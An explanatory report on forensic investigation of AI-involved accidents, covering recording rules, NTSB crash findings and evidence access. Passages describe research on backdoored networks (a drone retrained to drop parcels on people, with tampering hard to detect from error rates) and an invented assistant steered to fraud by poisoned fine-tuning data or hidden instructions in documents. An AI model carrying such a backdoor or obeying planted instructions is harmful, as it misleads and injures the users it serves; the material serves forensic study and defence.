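# Forensic investigation of accidents involving AI systems

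## What does the investigation of an AI-involved accident have to find out?

Forensic investigators of an accident involving an AI system use records, physical evidence and tests to try to establish what the system did and whether its behaviour caused the harm. The system may be a car that steers and brakes on its own, or pure software such as an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. Crashes of automated vehicles are the best documented cases because public bodies already investigate road deaths and publish their findings. Researchers call this work AI forensics, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that much of the literature uses the term for the use of AI to sort or recover evidence in ordinary digital forensics. Here it means the investigation of the AI system itself.

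An investigator faces these questions:

- Was the AI system in control at the time?
- What did it detect, and what did it decide to do?
- Which of the available data did it use, and which did it ignore?
- Which safety trade-offs shaped the decision?
- Would the harm have happened anyway?

It is often hard to determine whether a person or the system was in control. Under partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must keep watching the road. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task while engaged, with or without a human supervisor. In either case, control may change a second before impact because a person grabs the wheel or the system switches itself off, so the answer depends on which moment the investigator examines.

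Unused data is information that was available to the system but did not enter the decision under investigation, such as a radar echo that the software discarded as clutter. There may have been a good reason to discard it. A car that braked for every faint echo would keep stopping on clear motorways and could be hit from behind, so engineers set a threshold and accept that the car will sometimes miss a real obstacle. This is a safety trade-off, a design choice that lowers one risk or drawback by accepting more of another. An investigator who finds the discarded echo still has to find the reason for the threshold, which may be recorded in a design document rather than in the car.

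Physics can help establish whether the harm would have happened anyway. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 13.9² / (2 × 7), or 13.8 metres, to stop. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision, even with no reaction time. But full braking would cut the impact speed to √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 10), about 7.3 metres per second or 26 km/h, which a child is far more likely to survive. Software that failed to brake therefore did not cause the collision but may well have caused the death, so the investigator has to be clear about which of the two she is explaining.

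### Kinds of inquiry

One crash can set off several inquiries, and the people who run them need different answers.

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident in order to prevent another, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (2022), or NTSB, conducts these investigations. Under its rules of procedure, investigators establish the facts, and the board uses them to determine one or more "probable causes" and issue safety recommendations. It does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Its investigators can subpoena records and testimony, enter the crash site and take possession of wreckage, and the board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. Its investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected.

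The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for similar inspectors in Britain. They may demand information, search premises (normally with a warrant) and seize equipment where copying the data would not be enough. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to two years in prison. They can require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one the police suspect of an offence. Their reports may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on blame. An official copy of the Act marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as prospective, meaning not yet in force in that version.

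In a liability suit, the injured person seeks compensation and has to persuade a court that a defect or someone's carelessness caused the harm. American and British civil courts usually require proof that this is more likely than not. Each side gets evidence from the other under the court's rules on disclosure. In the US, judges also examine the expert's method. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) lists the judges' criteria: whether anyone has tested the procedure, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has passed peer review, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The error rate is hard to provide for methods this new.

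An American claimant can't use the safety investigators' conclusion in court either. The U.S. Code bars NTSB reports from civil actions for damages. In the July 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the regulation that applies this bar excludes the report containing the probable cause but allows the investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family can therefore show a jury what the car recorded, but has to prove the cause with its own experts.

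In a criminal inquiry, police and prosecutors try to find out whether a person or company committed an offence, and they must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Often they must also prove what the accused knew or intended. They can search, seize and arrest, but a suspect can generally refuse to answer questions. Under the British rules, a case can extend well beyond the crash itself. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence from December 2025, a company commits an offence if it gives false safety information about its self-driving vehicles or withholds information that the rules require. The offence is aggravated if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident and a vehicle then killed or seriously injured someone in an incident of that kind. To prove this, a prosecutor needs records from the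 company at least as much as records from the car. The document also describes a regulator that can suspend a vehicle's authorisation, order corrections or impose fines, but only the courts can impose criminal penalties.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how the finding will be used. Evidence that a braking threshold probably contributed to a death is a decent basis for a safety recommendation and might be enough to win a civil suit, but it would fall far short of what is needed to convict the engineer who set the threshold.

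### From sensor data to action

In the older design of automated vehicle, a chain of separate software modules runs many times a second. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and laser scans into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning scores possible paths for the car on collision risk, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and picks one. Control converts that path into a steering angle and commands to the brakes and motor.

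Suppose such a car hits a cyclist who was swerving round a parked van. Its log, the time-stamped record that software keeps of its inputs, internal states or actions, may preserve what each module passed to the next. If so, the investigator can check each module's output in turn to find the fault, and each possible fault needs a different repair. The perception module may not have listed the cyclist, or it may have listed him but the prediction module forecast that he would ride straight on. If the prediction was right, the planner may have scored the gap as wide enough, or it may have ordered the car to brake and the brakes failed.

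In an end-to-end driving system, a single neural network maps images to controls. Its developers typically train it on many hours of recorded driving, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until its steering and braking resemble those in the recordings. Nobody writes a rule for cyclists, and the network may have no part that corresponds to "cyclist". After a collision with a cyclist, investigators have the input images, the output command, and millions of unlabelled numbers in between. They can't tell from the log whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected him but miscalculated the gap, so they have to run experiments to find out.

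In practice, the difference between modular and end-to-end systems is less sharp. Perception modules are usually neural networks too, so investigators may learn from a modular system's log that perception missed the cyclist, but not why. Some end-to-end systems also produce a list of objects, for a screen or to help with training, but the steering may not have depended on that list.

The design also changes what ignoring data means. In a modular car, the discarded radar echo drops out at a definite step, which the log may show. In a single network, every pixel enters the computation, so the investigator has to determine how much it affected the output. Trade-offs are also harder to find in a trained network, because the balance between false alarms and missed hazards may result from the choice of training examples rather than from a threshold written in the code.

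In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) conclude that investigators can analyse a neural network's internals more readily than those of hand-written software, because a network repeats a few standard operations in a fixed order and so has a simpler flow of computation. That seems right for following the computation. Understanding it is harder because, as they also observe, the network's knowledge is stored in its parameters and comes from training data, which the investigator may not have.

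### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is an investigator's inability to see or understand how a system reached an output. The remedy depends on the cause. Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes in 2016, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Under concealment, the developer keeps components such as the training data inside the organisation. Under illiteracy, the person examining the components lacks the skill to read them. Cognitive mismatch can remain even when an expert has access to every component, because the network's calculation runs over so many dimensions at once that it does not translate into reasons a person could follow.

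A legal order to disclose can overcome secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a fairly ordinary statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade-secret law did not prevent it. Hiring an expert can overcome illiteracy, but neither measure does much about the mismatch. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) presents systems with a built-in capacity to explain themselves as a promising way to reduce both illiteracy and mismatch, though they help an investigator only if their explanations match the actual computation.

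*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* takes up Anders Søgaard's distinction between two parts of the mismatch, training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot work out how the training data produced the network's parameters. Inference opacity means that they cannot work out why the model turns a given input into a given output. An accident can raise both problems, since investigators may need to explain why the car braked late on this occasion (inference) and why it tends to brake late for cyclists (training).

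Companies have an interest in passing off secrecy as complexity. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because the decision-maker chose the algorithm, explainable models often perform nearly as well, and useful disclosures are often feasible even for models nobody can explain. The point about performance probably doesn't apply to driving from camera images, where no simple, readable model comes close. But even there, a manufacturer that cannot explain its network can hand over its logs, its test results and the exact version that was running.

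### AI forensics as a field

In 2019, Baggili and Behzadan offered the first working definition of AI forensics, as the collection, analysis and reporting of digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They modelled it on digital forensics, the extraction of evidence from computers to a legal standard. Their questions for the investigator mix the work of safety investigators with that of the courts. They include what sequence of events led to the failure, whether malice was involved, who was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

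They sorted the evidence by source: the training process and its data, the underlying hardware (including a machine's sensors) and basic software, the application around the model, and the model itself. They also complained that AI safety researchers and forensic scientists were not working together.

A year later, Schneider and Breitinger considered systems that someone has deliberately made malicious. Their fictitious example is a delivery drone whose owner retrains it to drop its parcel on a person. To see whether an investigator could detect this, they trained 30 untampered image-recognition networks and 30 for each of two kinds of tampering, then measured the error on the ordinary images that should trigger the drop. Untampered networks got 40% of these wrong. When the attacker had replaced the training images for that action with his own, the error rose to 99%, which is easy to spot.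 When he had kept the ordinary images and added his own, the error was 42%, almost the same as for untampered networks.

The error across all image classes was 44% in every condition. Schneider and Breitinger admit that these networks are weak, but the result is a useful warning for accidents too. Investigators may learn nothing from a system's average performance about what it does in the situation that led to the accident.

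The field is still fragmented. Dehghantanha and Homayoun wrote in August 2026 that each part is typically tied to one type of system or to an unstated assumption about how much the investigator can access. They propose organising the whole subject by the investigator's level of access.

### How access limits the conclusion

White-box access means access to the model's internals and training data. Grey-box access means access only to logs and deployment records, such as the instructions the system received and the actions it took. Black-box access means access only to inputs and outputs. (Schneider and Breitinger define the labels differently, using white-box for access to the source code, grey-box for access to a compiled model and black-box for access to inputs and outputs.) Real cases don't always fit these categories, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data,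 or the logs without the instructions.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented incident. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant uses standing instructions, a searchable document store and the customer's history, and it can carry out transactions through a tool guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, corrupted a document in the store or hidden instructions in a text that the assistant read. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. Investigators should also consider that there may have been no attack, and that the model may have caused the harm while working as built.

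The developer has white-box access. It traces the steering behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a conclusion that Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as high confidence.

The firm that deployed the assistant has grey-box access. It compares its logs, documents and records of tool use, and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. This leaves fewer possible causes, but the firm cannot look inside the model, so its finding gets medium confidence.

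The regulator has black-box access. It can see the harmful outputs, whatever the firm passes on, and the version number of a model that the developer has since updated. It can build a substitute model that imitates the original and use it to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic. But it cannot tell on its own whether the fault lay in the model or in its input, so its conclusion gets low confidence. This gets worse with time because some of the evidence is lost within moments, and the training data, which lasts longest, usually stays with the developer.

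The grades call for some caution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the case, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a body of real investigations. They also describe the techniques behind the developer's finding as indicators, not automatic proof, because in large models the techniques are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. In this example, the developer has the best access, but its own product is under suspicion. A regulator who reads "high confidence" in the developer's report is therefore relying on the developer's word unless someone outside the company can repeat the analysis.

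## What do AI systems record, and what is lost?

Most of what happens inside an AI system is lost within seconds unless someone had arranged to record it. Investigators of ordinary computers copy data in "order of volatility", starting with whatever will disappear soonest. They copy memory first, then disks, then archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-layer order for AI systems. They describe it mostly for language-model assistants, but it also fits a car reasonably well.

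### From processor memory to training data

The first data to be lost is in the memory of the processor that runs the neural network. This memory holds the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. In a language model, it also holds a cache of results for the text processed so far. This data is the closest thing to a direct record of the decision, but it is overwritten by the next request or, in a car, by the next camera image a fraction of a second later. Investigators can rarely recover it after an incident with current tools, so the system must already have a built-in way to capture it.

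The model's full input is nearly as short-lived. A customer's question is only part of that input, which also includes the model's standing instructions and any documents the software has just retrieved. Unless the software logs all of it, the full input usually disappears with the request. Network traffic, including the commands an agent sends to its tools, survives only if someone was capturing it. The host computer's memory, which holds the running program around the model, lasts until the machine restarts. Investigators can copy this memory with established methods, but they have few tools to interpret the AI software's data structures in the copy.

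Logs come fifth and are usually easy to collect if they exist, but often they don't. Retrieval stores, the document collections that a model searches, come next. A store survives the incident, but people add, delete and re-index documents, so a copy made today may lack the document that led to the model's error last month. Investigators can recover agent traces, the saved records of an agent's actions and its accumulated memory, where the surrounding software keeps them.

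The model's weights are stable, and anyone who holds them can easily copy them. The training data and the records of how the developer used it last longest.

This order is only a guide. Logs that a company deletes after 30 days will disappear sooner than the contents of a document store that nobody edits. A car's log may never reach permanent storage if the crash cuts the power first.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the party first affected by an incident is often least able to obtain the evidence that best explains it. The short-lived layers of evidence exist only if the operator set up recording in advance, and the injured person had no say in that. The lasting layers usually stay with the developer. If an AI assistant moved someone's savings, that person may have only a chat transcript. Even a car's crash data can end up in dispute, as it did in the *Benavides* lawsuit against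 Tesla. The problem is worst for questions about why a system acted as it did, whereas one line of a log may be enough to establish whether the system was switched on.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators also have to be able to prove that nobody has altered the evidence since they collected it. The standard tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any size, even hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the hashes calculated at collection and in court match, the file is the same. A digital signature also proves who vouched for it.

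A hash can reveal changes made to a file after the hash was taken, but it can't show that the file was accurate or complete to begin with. If a manufacturer extracts the data from a damaged car, decrypts it and hands over the result, a hash taken at the handover doesn't cover the extraction or decryption. Those steps need other safeguards, such as having an investigator watch the extraction and keeping the original module so that somebody can repeat it.

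Investigators take a snapshot of evidence that keeps changing, which is a copy fixed at a known time. The firm in the fraudulent-adviser example would freeze its document store, its logs and the configuration in use, and record a hash and a time for each. The snapshot shows the store as it was when the firm copied it, which may be weeks after the harm. The chain of custody then documents who held each item, when it changed hands and what anyone did to it.

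None of this helps if the system has changed. An investigator with a copy of a hard disk can examine it again years later, but one who can only query a model over the internet, like the regulator in the same example, depends on the provider not having updated it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field needs "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material that produced it. There is no standard way to provide such a link yet.

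### What the law requires systems to record

An investigation depends heavily on what someone arranged to record, but the legal requirements for recording are considerably less demanding than one might expect.

In the United States, 49 CFR Part 563 governs event data recorders, the devices that store a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. It does not require a car to have one, but almost every new car does, and a recorder has to meet the rule's minimum. The required fields are:

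- speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on, over the last seconds before the crash
- the change in speed during the impact, its maximum, and when the maximum occurred
- the driver's seat belt status, the airbag warning lamp, and when the front airbags deployed
- the number of impacts and the time between them
- the count of ignition cycles at the crash and at the download, and whether the recording is complete.

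The rule lets manufacturers choose whether to record some fields, including steering angle and anti-lock brake activity. It does not cover sound or video, and it has no field for whether an automated system was driving. Its great strength is access to the required data, because manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required vehicles to record for longer before a crash, but has not added to the data fields they must record. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the pre-crash minimum from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten a second, or from about 10 readings to about 200. Manufacturers were to comply by September 2027, but two industry bodies and the carmaker FCA US petitioned the agency to reconsider, and NHTSA (2025) proposed a delay. The latest amendment (NHTSA,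 2026), which took effect on 17 June 2026, sets a four-year phase-in, with 25 per cent compliance in the first stage, starting on 1 September 2028. Before that date, a new car can comply with a recording of 5 seconds.

UN Regulation No. 157 deals directly with automation. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane on a motorway while the driver stands ready to take over on request. It applies in countries that have adopted it, which the United States has not, and it does not cover partial automation. The car must have a data storage system for automated driving that makes an entry whenever one of these things happens:

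- the system switches on or off, with the reason for switching off (a button, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator)
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason (for example, a planned exit, an unexpected event, an absent driver or a fault)
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop
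- the event data recorder triggers, or the car detects a collision
- the system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to about a second, and if several entries share a time, the record must preserve their order. An investigator can therefore tell whether the driver took over before or after the impact, though perhaps not by how many tenths of a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. The record doesn't include speeds, images or a list of detected objects.

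The EU AI Act takes a broader and vaguer approach. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in operation and follow its performance after sale. The Act specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to record. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a rejected applicant who learns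 of a pattern of discrimination a year later.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Cars are largely outside both articles because Article 2 of the Act leaves them to vehicle legislation.

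Set against the investigator's questions, the three sets of rules look like this:

| Question | US event data recorder | UN R157 storage | EU AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the AI system in control? | No field for it, though pedal data may reveal an override | Yes, to about a second | If the provider chose to log it |
| What did it detect and decide? | No | Emergency manoeuvres and takeover requests only | If the provider chose to log it |
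| Which data did it use or ignore? | No | No | Matching inputs in biometric identification; otherwise the provider's choice |
| Which trade-offs shaped the decision? | No | No | No, though design documents may help |
| Would the harm have happened anyway? | Partly, from speed and braking | No | Rarely |

Neither of the two vehicle rules requires the evidence that would explain why a system failed to detect an obstacle. Both were sensible responses to narrower problems. Part 563 mostly helps engineers study crash forces and airbags, and the UN rule mostly helps determine whether the person or the machine was driving.

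### Two crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is the most detailed public account so far of what a partially automated car records and what it doesn't. It covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night while using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, one hit a Honda at about 75 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, the other was doing 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died.

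Each car had several separate sources of data. The airbag module contained the event data recorder, which local police could read themselves. It recorded five seconds of speed, pedal and steering data, which showed that neither driver braked or swerved. Ford had also chosen to record whether automatic emergency braking was on and whether the car had requested it. In both crashes the system was on, but the car did not request braking.

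A second module monitored the driver, storing five seconds of gaze data and one photograph of the driver taken two seconds before impact. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

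In Philadelphia, the module recorded that the driver's gaze was on the road for all five seconds, and the software classified her as attentive with high confidence. The photograph shows a dark object in her left hand, in front of her face. Investigators concluded that she was probably using a phone, and that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in her line of sight. The entry "eyes on road" was the software's estimate, and it was probably wrong. If the module had kept only that estimate and not the image, investigators would have had seemingly strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

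The third source, the BlueCruise module, should have shown what the car detected, but in San Antonio it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the recording failed. Investigators could establish that the car did not try to brake, but not whether its radar had picked up the Honda and the software had discarded the echo, or whether no sensor had detected the Honda at all.

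In Philadelphia the module worked and recorded five readings a second for the last two seconds before impact. At first the record shows a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and well to the right, which was a car that had just swerved round the obstruction. It shows no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact. At 0.4 seconds, the combined camera and radar system reported a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. The camera had not detected a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection probably came from radar alone. A collision warning was requested in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and the module did not record whether the driver received it.

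The Philadelphia record contains a detection that the system ignored, but not the reason for ignoring it. Ford told investigators that its emergency braking needs high confidence from the camera and radar together, and that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. Above 65 mph, the cruise control also ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because of the danger of braking for signs and bridges. This trade-off was not in the car's data or the owner's manual, and investigators learned of it from Ford.

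Two seconds is also a very short record. At 71 mph, or 31.8 metres per second, the car covered about 64 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 72 metres to stop. With the harder braking that the NTSB assumes for a dry road, it would have needed roughly 55 metres, including the time the brakes take to build up force. The recording therefore begins at about the last point when braking could have prevented the collision. It doesn't show what the car detected or missed earlier, when there was comfortable time to react. It was also too short to show how the swerving car had been moving, and so whether that car had suddenly revealed the Hyundai. The camera images were only 120 by 160 pixels, taken one second apart.

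Ford also received data over the air from a sample of cars. One programme recorded driving data every second, but its record ended five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and contained none of the Philadelphia trip. Another recorded changes in the driver's gaze and showed that the San Antonio driver had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact. None of the sources recorded whether the speed-limiting version of cruise control was on, or which speed limit it had detected. The Philadelphia investigation therefore lacked this information, although speed mattered a lot in that crash. The car's map gave the limit as 55 mph and did not include the roadworks.

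Access was as much of a problem as recording. Ford technicians had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the BlueCruise and driver-monitoring modules, and the driver-monitoring module required a special tool from a supplier. According to the NTSB, without this help neither its investigators nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the first crash only after two weeks, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and of the second only after a month, when federal investigators called. Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they can only report those they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and mostly learned of them from data its cars sent back. Ford reported 35. A gap this large is probably partly due to crashes the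 other companies never hear about, though Tesla's cars may well also crash more often with these systems on.

### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond, because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. The inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. Her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise also contributed.

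These findings rest more on the driver data than on the perception data, as expected given which modules worked, but they are still well supported. The drivers were responsible for watching the road, and investigators judged that both had enough time to see the hazard. However, "inability to detect and respond" combines two failures that would need different repairs, and the missing San Antonio record would have been the natural way to distinguish them.

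The basic recorder was more useful for working out whether the harm would have happened anyway. Using only a speed, a distance and an assumption about the brakes, the NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked hard from 146 feet (45 metres) away, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. The NTSB cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76 per cent for the higher speed and under 1 per cent for the lower.

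The board formally found that, without a federal recording requirement, critical information about these systems remains "inconsistent and inaccessible" to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers. It had asked for such a requirement in 2017. NHTSA planned to propose extra recorder fields but dropped the plan in 2025. The board contrasts the US with the EU, where new cars must record the status of their accident-avoidance systems.

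In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended to NHTSA that new cars capable of partial automation notify the manufacturer of any crash that the manufacturer has to report (H-26-2). It also recommended that Part 563 require these cars to record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or rejected an attempt to engage it, which alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in the automation, emergency braking and related systems (H-26-3).

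This would settle who was in control, and police could read the data without the manufacturer's help because Part 563 requires a commercially available tool for the data it covers. It would help much less in establishing what the car detected. The minimum list omits detected objects, confidence scores and camera images, so even if a car met the list in full, investigators might be unable to tell whether it had registered the vehicle it hit. Such data helped partly explain the Philadelphia crash, and its absence left the San Antonio crash unclear.

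### The crash in Katy

Sometimes the basic fields are enough to change the explanation of an accident. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, failed to turn at the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. Local authorities initially gave the same account, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

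The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a partial automation system despite its name. But data from the car indicated that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Both accounts of the software can be true, since a driver can engage a system and then override it. A recorder that stored only "engaged: yes" would have led investigators to suspect the software. The accelerator position, which even the oldest version of Part 563 requires, corrected that impression. In San Antonio, the investigators knew that BlueCruise was on and that the driver had not overridden it, but they needed the perception data that the car had failed to save.

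Tesla was also much quicker than Ford. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* notes that one of its vice-presidents published the pedal reading on social media in June. A manufacturer that gets its data early can explain a crash to the public before anyone outside the company can check the explanation. The preliminary report supported the vice-president weeks later, but the investigators have not determined a probable cause. A pedal reading can show how far the driver pressed the pedal, but not why.

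### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an equivalent of the flight recorders that aircraft have had for decades. The device would continuously record sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, they argued that it would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to holding anyone responsible.

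*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a draft open standard published in 2022, describes a recorder for robots that deal directly with people, for example as companions in a care home. The recorder can be a separate device or software, and it securely logs sensor data, commands to motors and other actuators, and the robot's control decisions. If a robot knocked over a resident, the log might show that its bumper registered the contact, that the controller had decided to drive to the charging point, and that the wheels kept turning for two seconds. An event data recorder would have recorded the movement but not the decision. The test car in the 2018 Tempe crash kept a somewhat similar log of its decisions, so the idea is practicable for road vehicles.

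Privacy is the most serious objection to recording. A robot in a bedroom would record people undressing, arguing or talking to their doctors, and visitors may not know that it is there. Police, insurers and employers would have reasons to want the data. The usual reply is to keep recordings on the device, encrypt them, overwrite them after a short time and save them only when an incident occurs. That would remove most of the risk, but a recording survives only if something triggers the save. If a robot doesn't notice that a resident has fallen, its data won't mark the fall as an incident, and the recording may be gone by the time a nurse arrives. Storing the software's conclusions and discarding the images would also protect privacy, but the Philadelphia photograph is a good argument against doing that everywhere.

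The objection about storage depends on what the recorder keeps. A car with eight two-megapixel cameras, running at 30 frames a second with three bytes per pixel, produces 1.44 gigabytes of uncompressed video a second. Over 25 hours, the length of recording that large aircraft keep, that comes to about 130 terabytes, which is too much for a family car. But a list of 100 detected objects, at 50 bytes each and updated ten times a second, takes only 4.5 gigabytes over the same period. The last 30 seconds of raw video would add about 43 gigabytes, and compression would make that much smaller. A reasonable design could therefore keep object lists and decisions for a day and full images for the final half-minute, far more than the two seconds and six thumbnail images of the BlueCruise module.

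Cost is harder to judge. Cars already contain the sensors, the processors and some storage, so the extra hardware probably costs little compared with the vehicle, but redesigning and testing a recorder that survives crashes takes time. Even when NHTSA only lengthened the recording of existing fields, it granted manufacturers a delay and a phase-in, citing production cycles and technical feasibility. The cost objection is stronger for companies that sell inexpensive home robots, because they have less hardware to build on and smaller margins. An open standard would help a little, because small companies wouldn't each have to design their own format.

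A black box can log a decision only if the system makes it as a distinct step. In a modular system, it can easily save the planner's choice and the scores behind it, but with an end-to-end network it can save only the images, the command and the version of the weights.

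## How do investigators get evidence that the manufacturer holds?

The manufacturer usually has the data that would explain an accident, the tools to read it and the staff who understand it. Safety investigators can bring the company into the inquiry, a regulator can order it to report, and an injured person can ask a court to make the company hand over evidence. All three routes depend at some point on the company searching its own records honestly and competently.

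### The manufacturer as a party

The NTSB investigates accidents in aviation, rail, shipping, pipelines and road traffic, so it cannot employ a specialist in every product. Under its party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident to send technical experts. A carmaker, a parts supplier and the local police might all be parties to one investigation. Their experts work in groups led by NTSB staff and examine wreckage, help decode data and check the factual reports for errors. A party can also submit its own proposed findings, but it does not take part in the board's analysis or its vote on the probable cause.

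The NTSB's rules bar lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents a claimant from being parties to an investigation. They also forbid parties to publish information from the investigation without the NTSB's approval. In 2018, a Tesla hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. During the investigation, Tesla published statements about the driver's behaviour based on the car's data. The NTSB revoked the company's party status for this, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. Tesla still had to supply data, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas.

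Investigators have good practical reasons to rely on the manufacturer's engineers. An outsider can understand little of a log full of abbreviated field names and numerical codes. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, investigators needed Ford to explain why the system had ignored a vehicle that it had detected. The manufacturer can also correct a fault in its other cars at once, without waiting for a final report, which may take two years. Sometimes only the company has the software needed to interpret the data, as with what Uber supplied after the 2018 Tempe crash.

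But these engineers work for a company that may face a lawsuit. They know which records the system normally keeps, so they are also best placed to leave one out, and an outsider is unlikely to notice. The injured and the bereaved cannot be parties to the investigation, while the manufacturer learns facts early that it may later need against them in court.

Investigators can reduce the risk by extracting the data and interpreting it in separate steps. They can copy the whole memory before the company touches it, then ask for the decoding software and a list of every field. They can check the decoded speed against the event data recorder and the damage, and compare the company's explanation of a threshold with design documents written before the crash. A claim that a record does not exist is the hardest to check, but with these precautions the engineers' help is probably worth accepting despite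 their conflict of interest.

### Reports to the regulator

NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, gets much of its information by ordering companies to provide it. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash therefore still counts if the system switched itself off one second before the collision. For partial automation, companies must report only serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious cases from one day to five.

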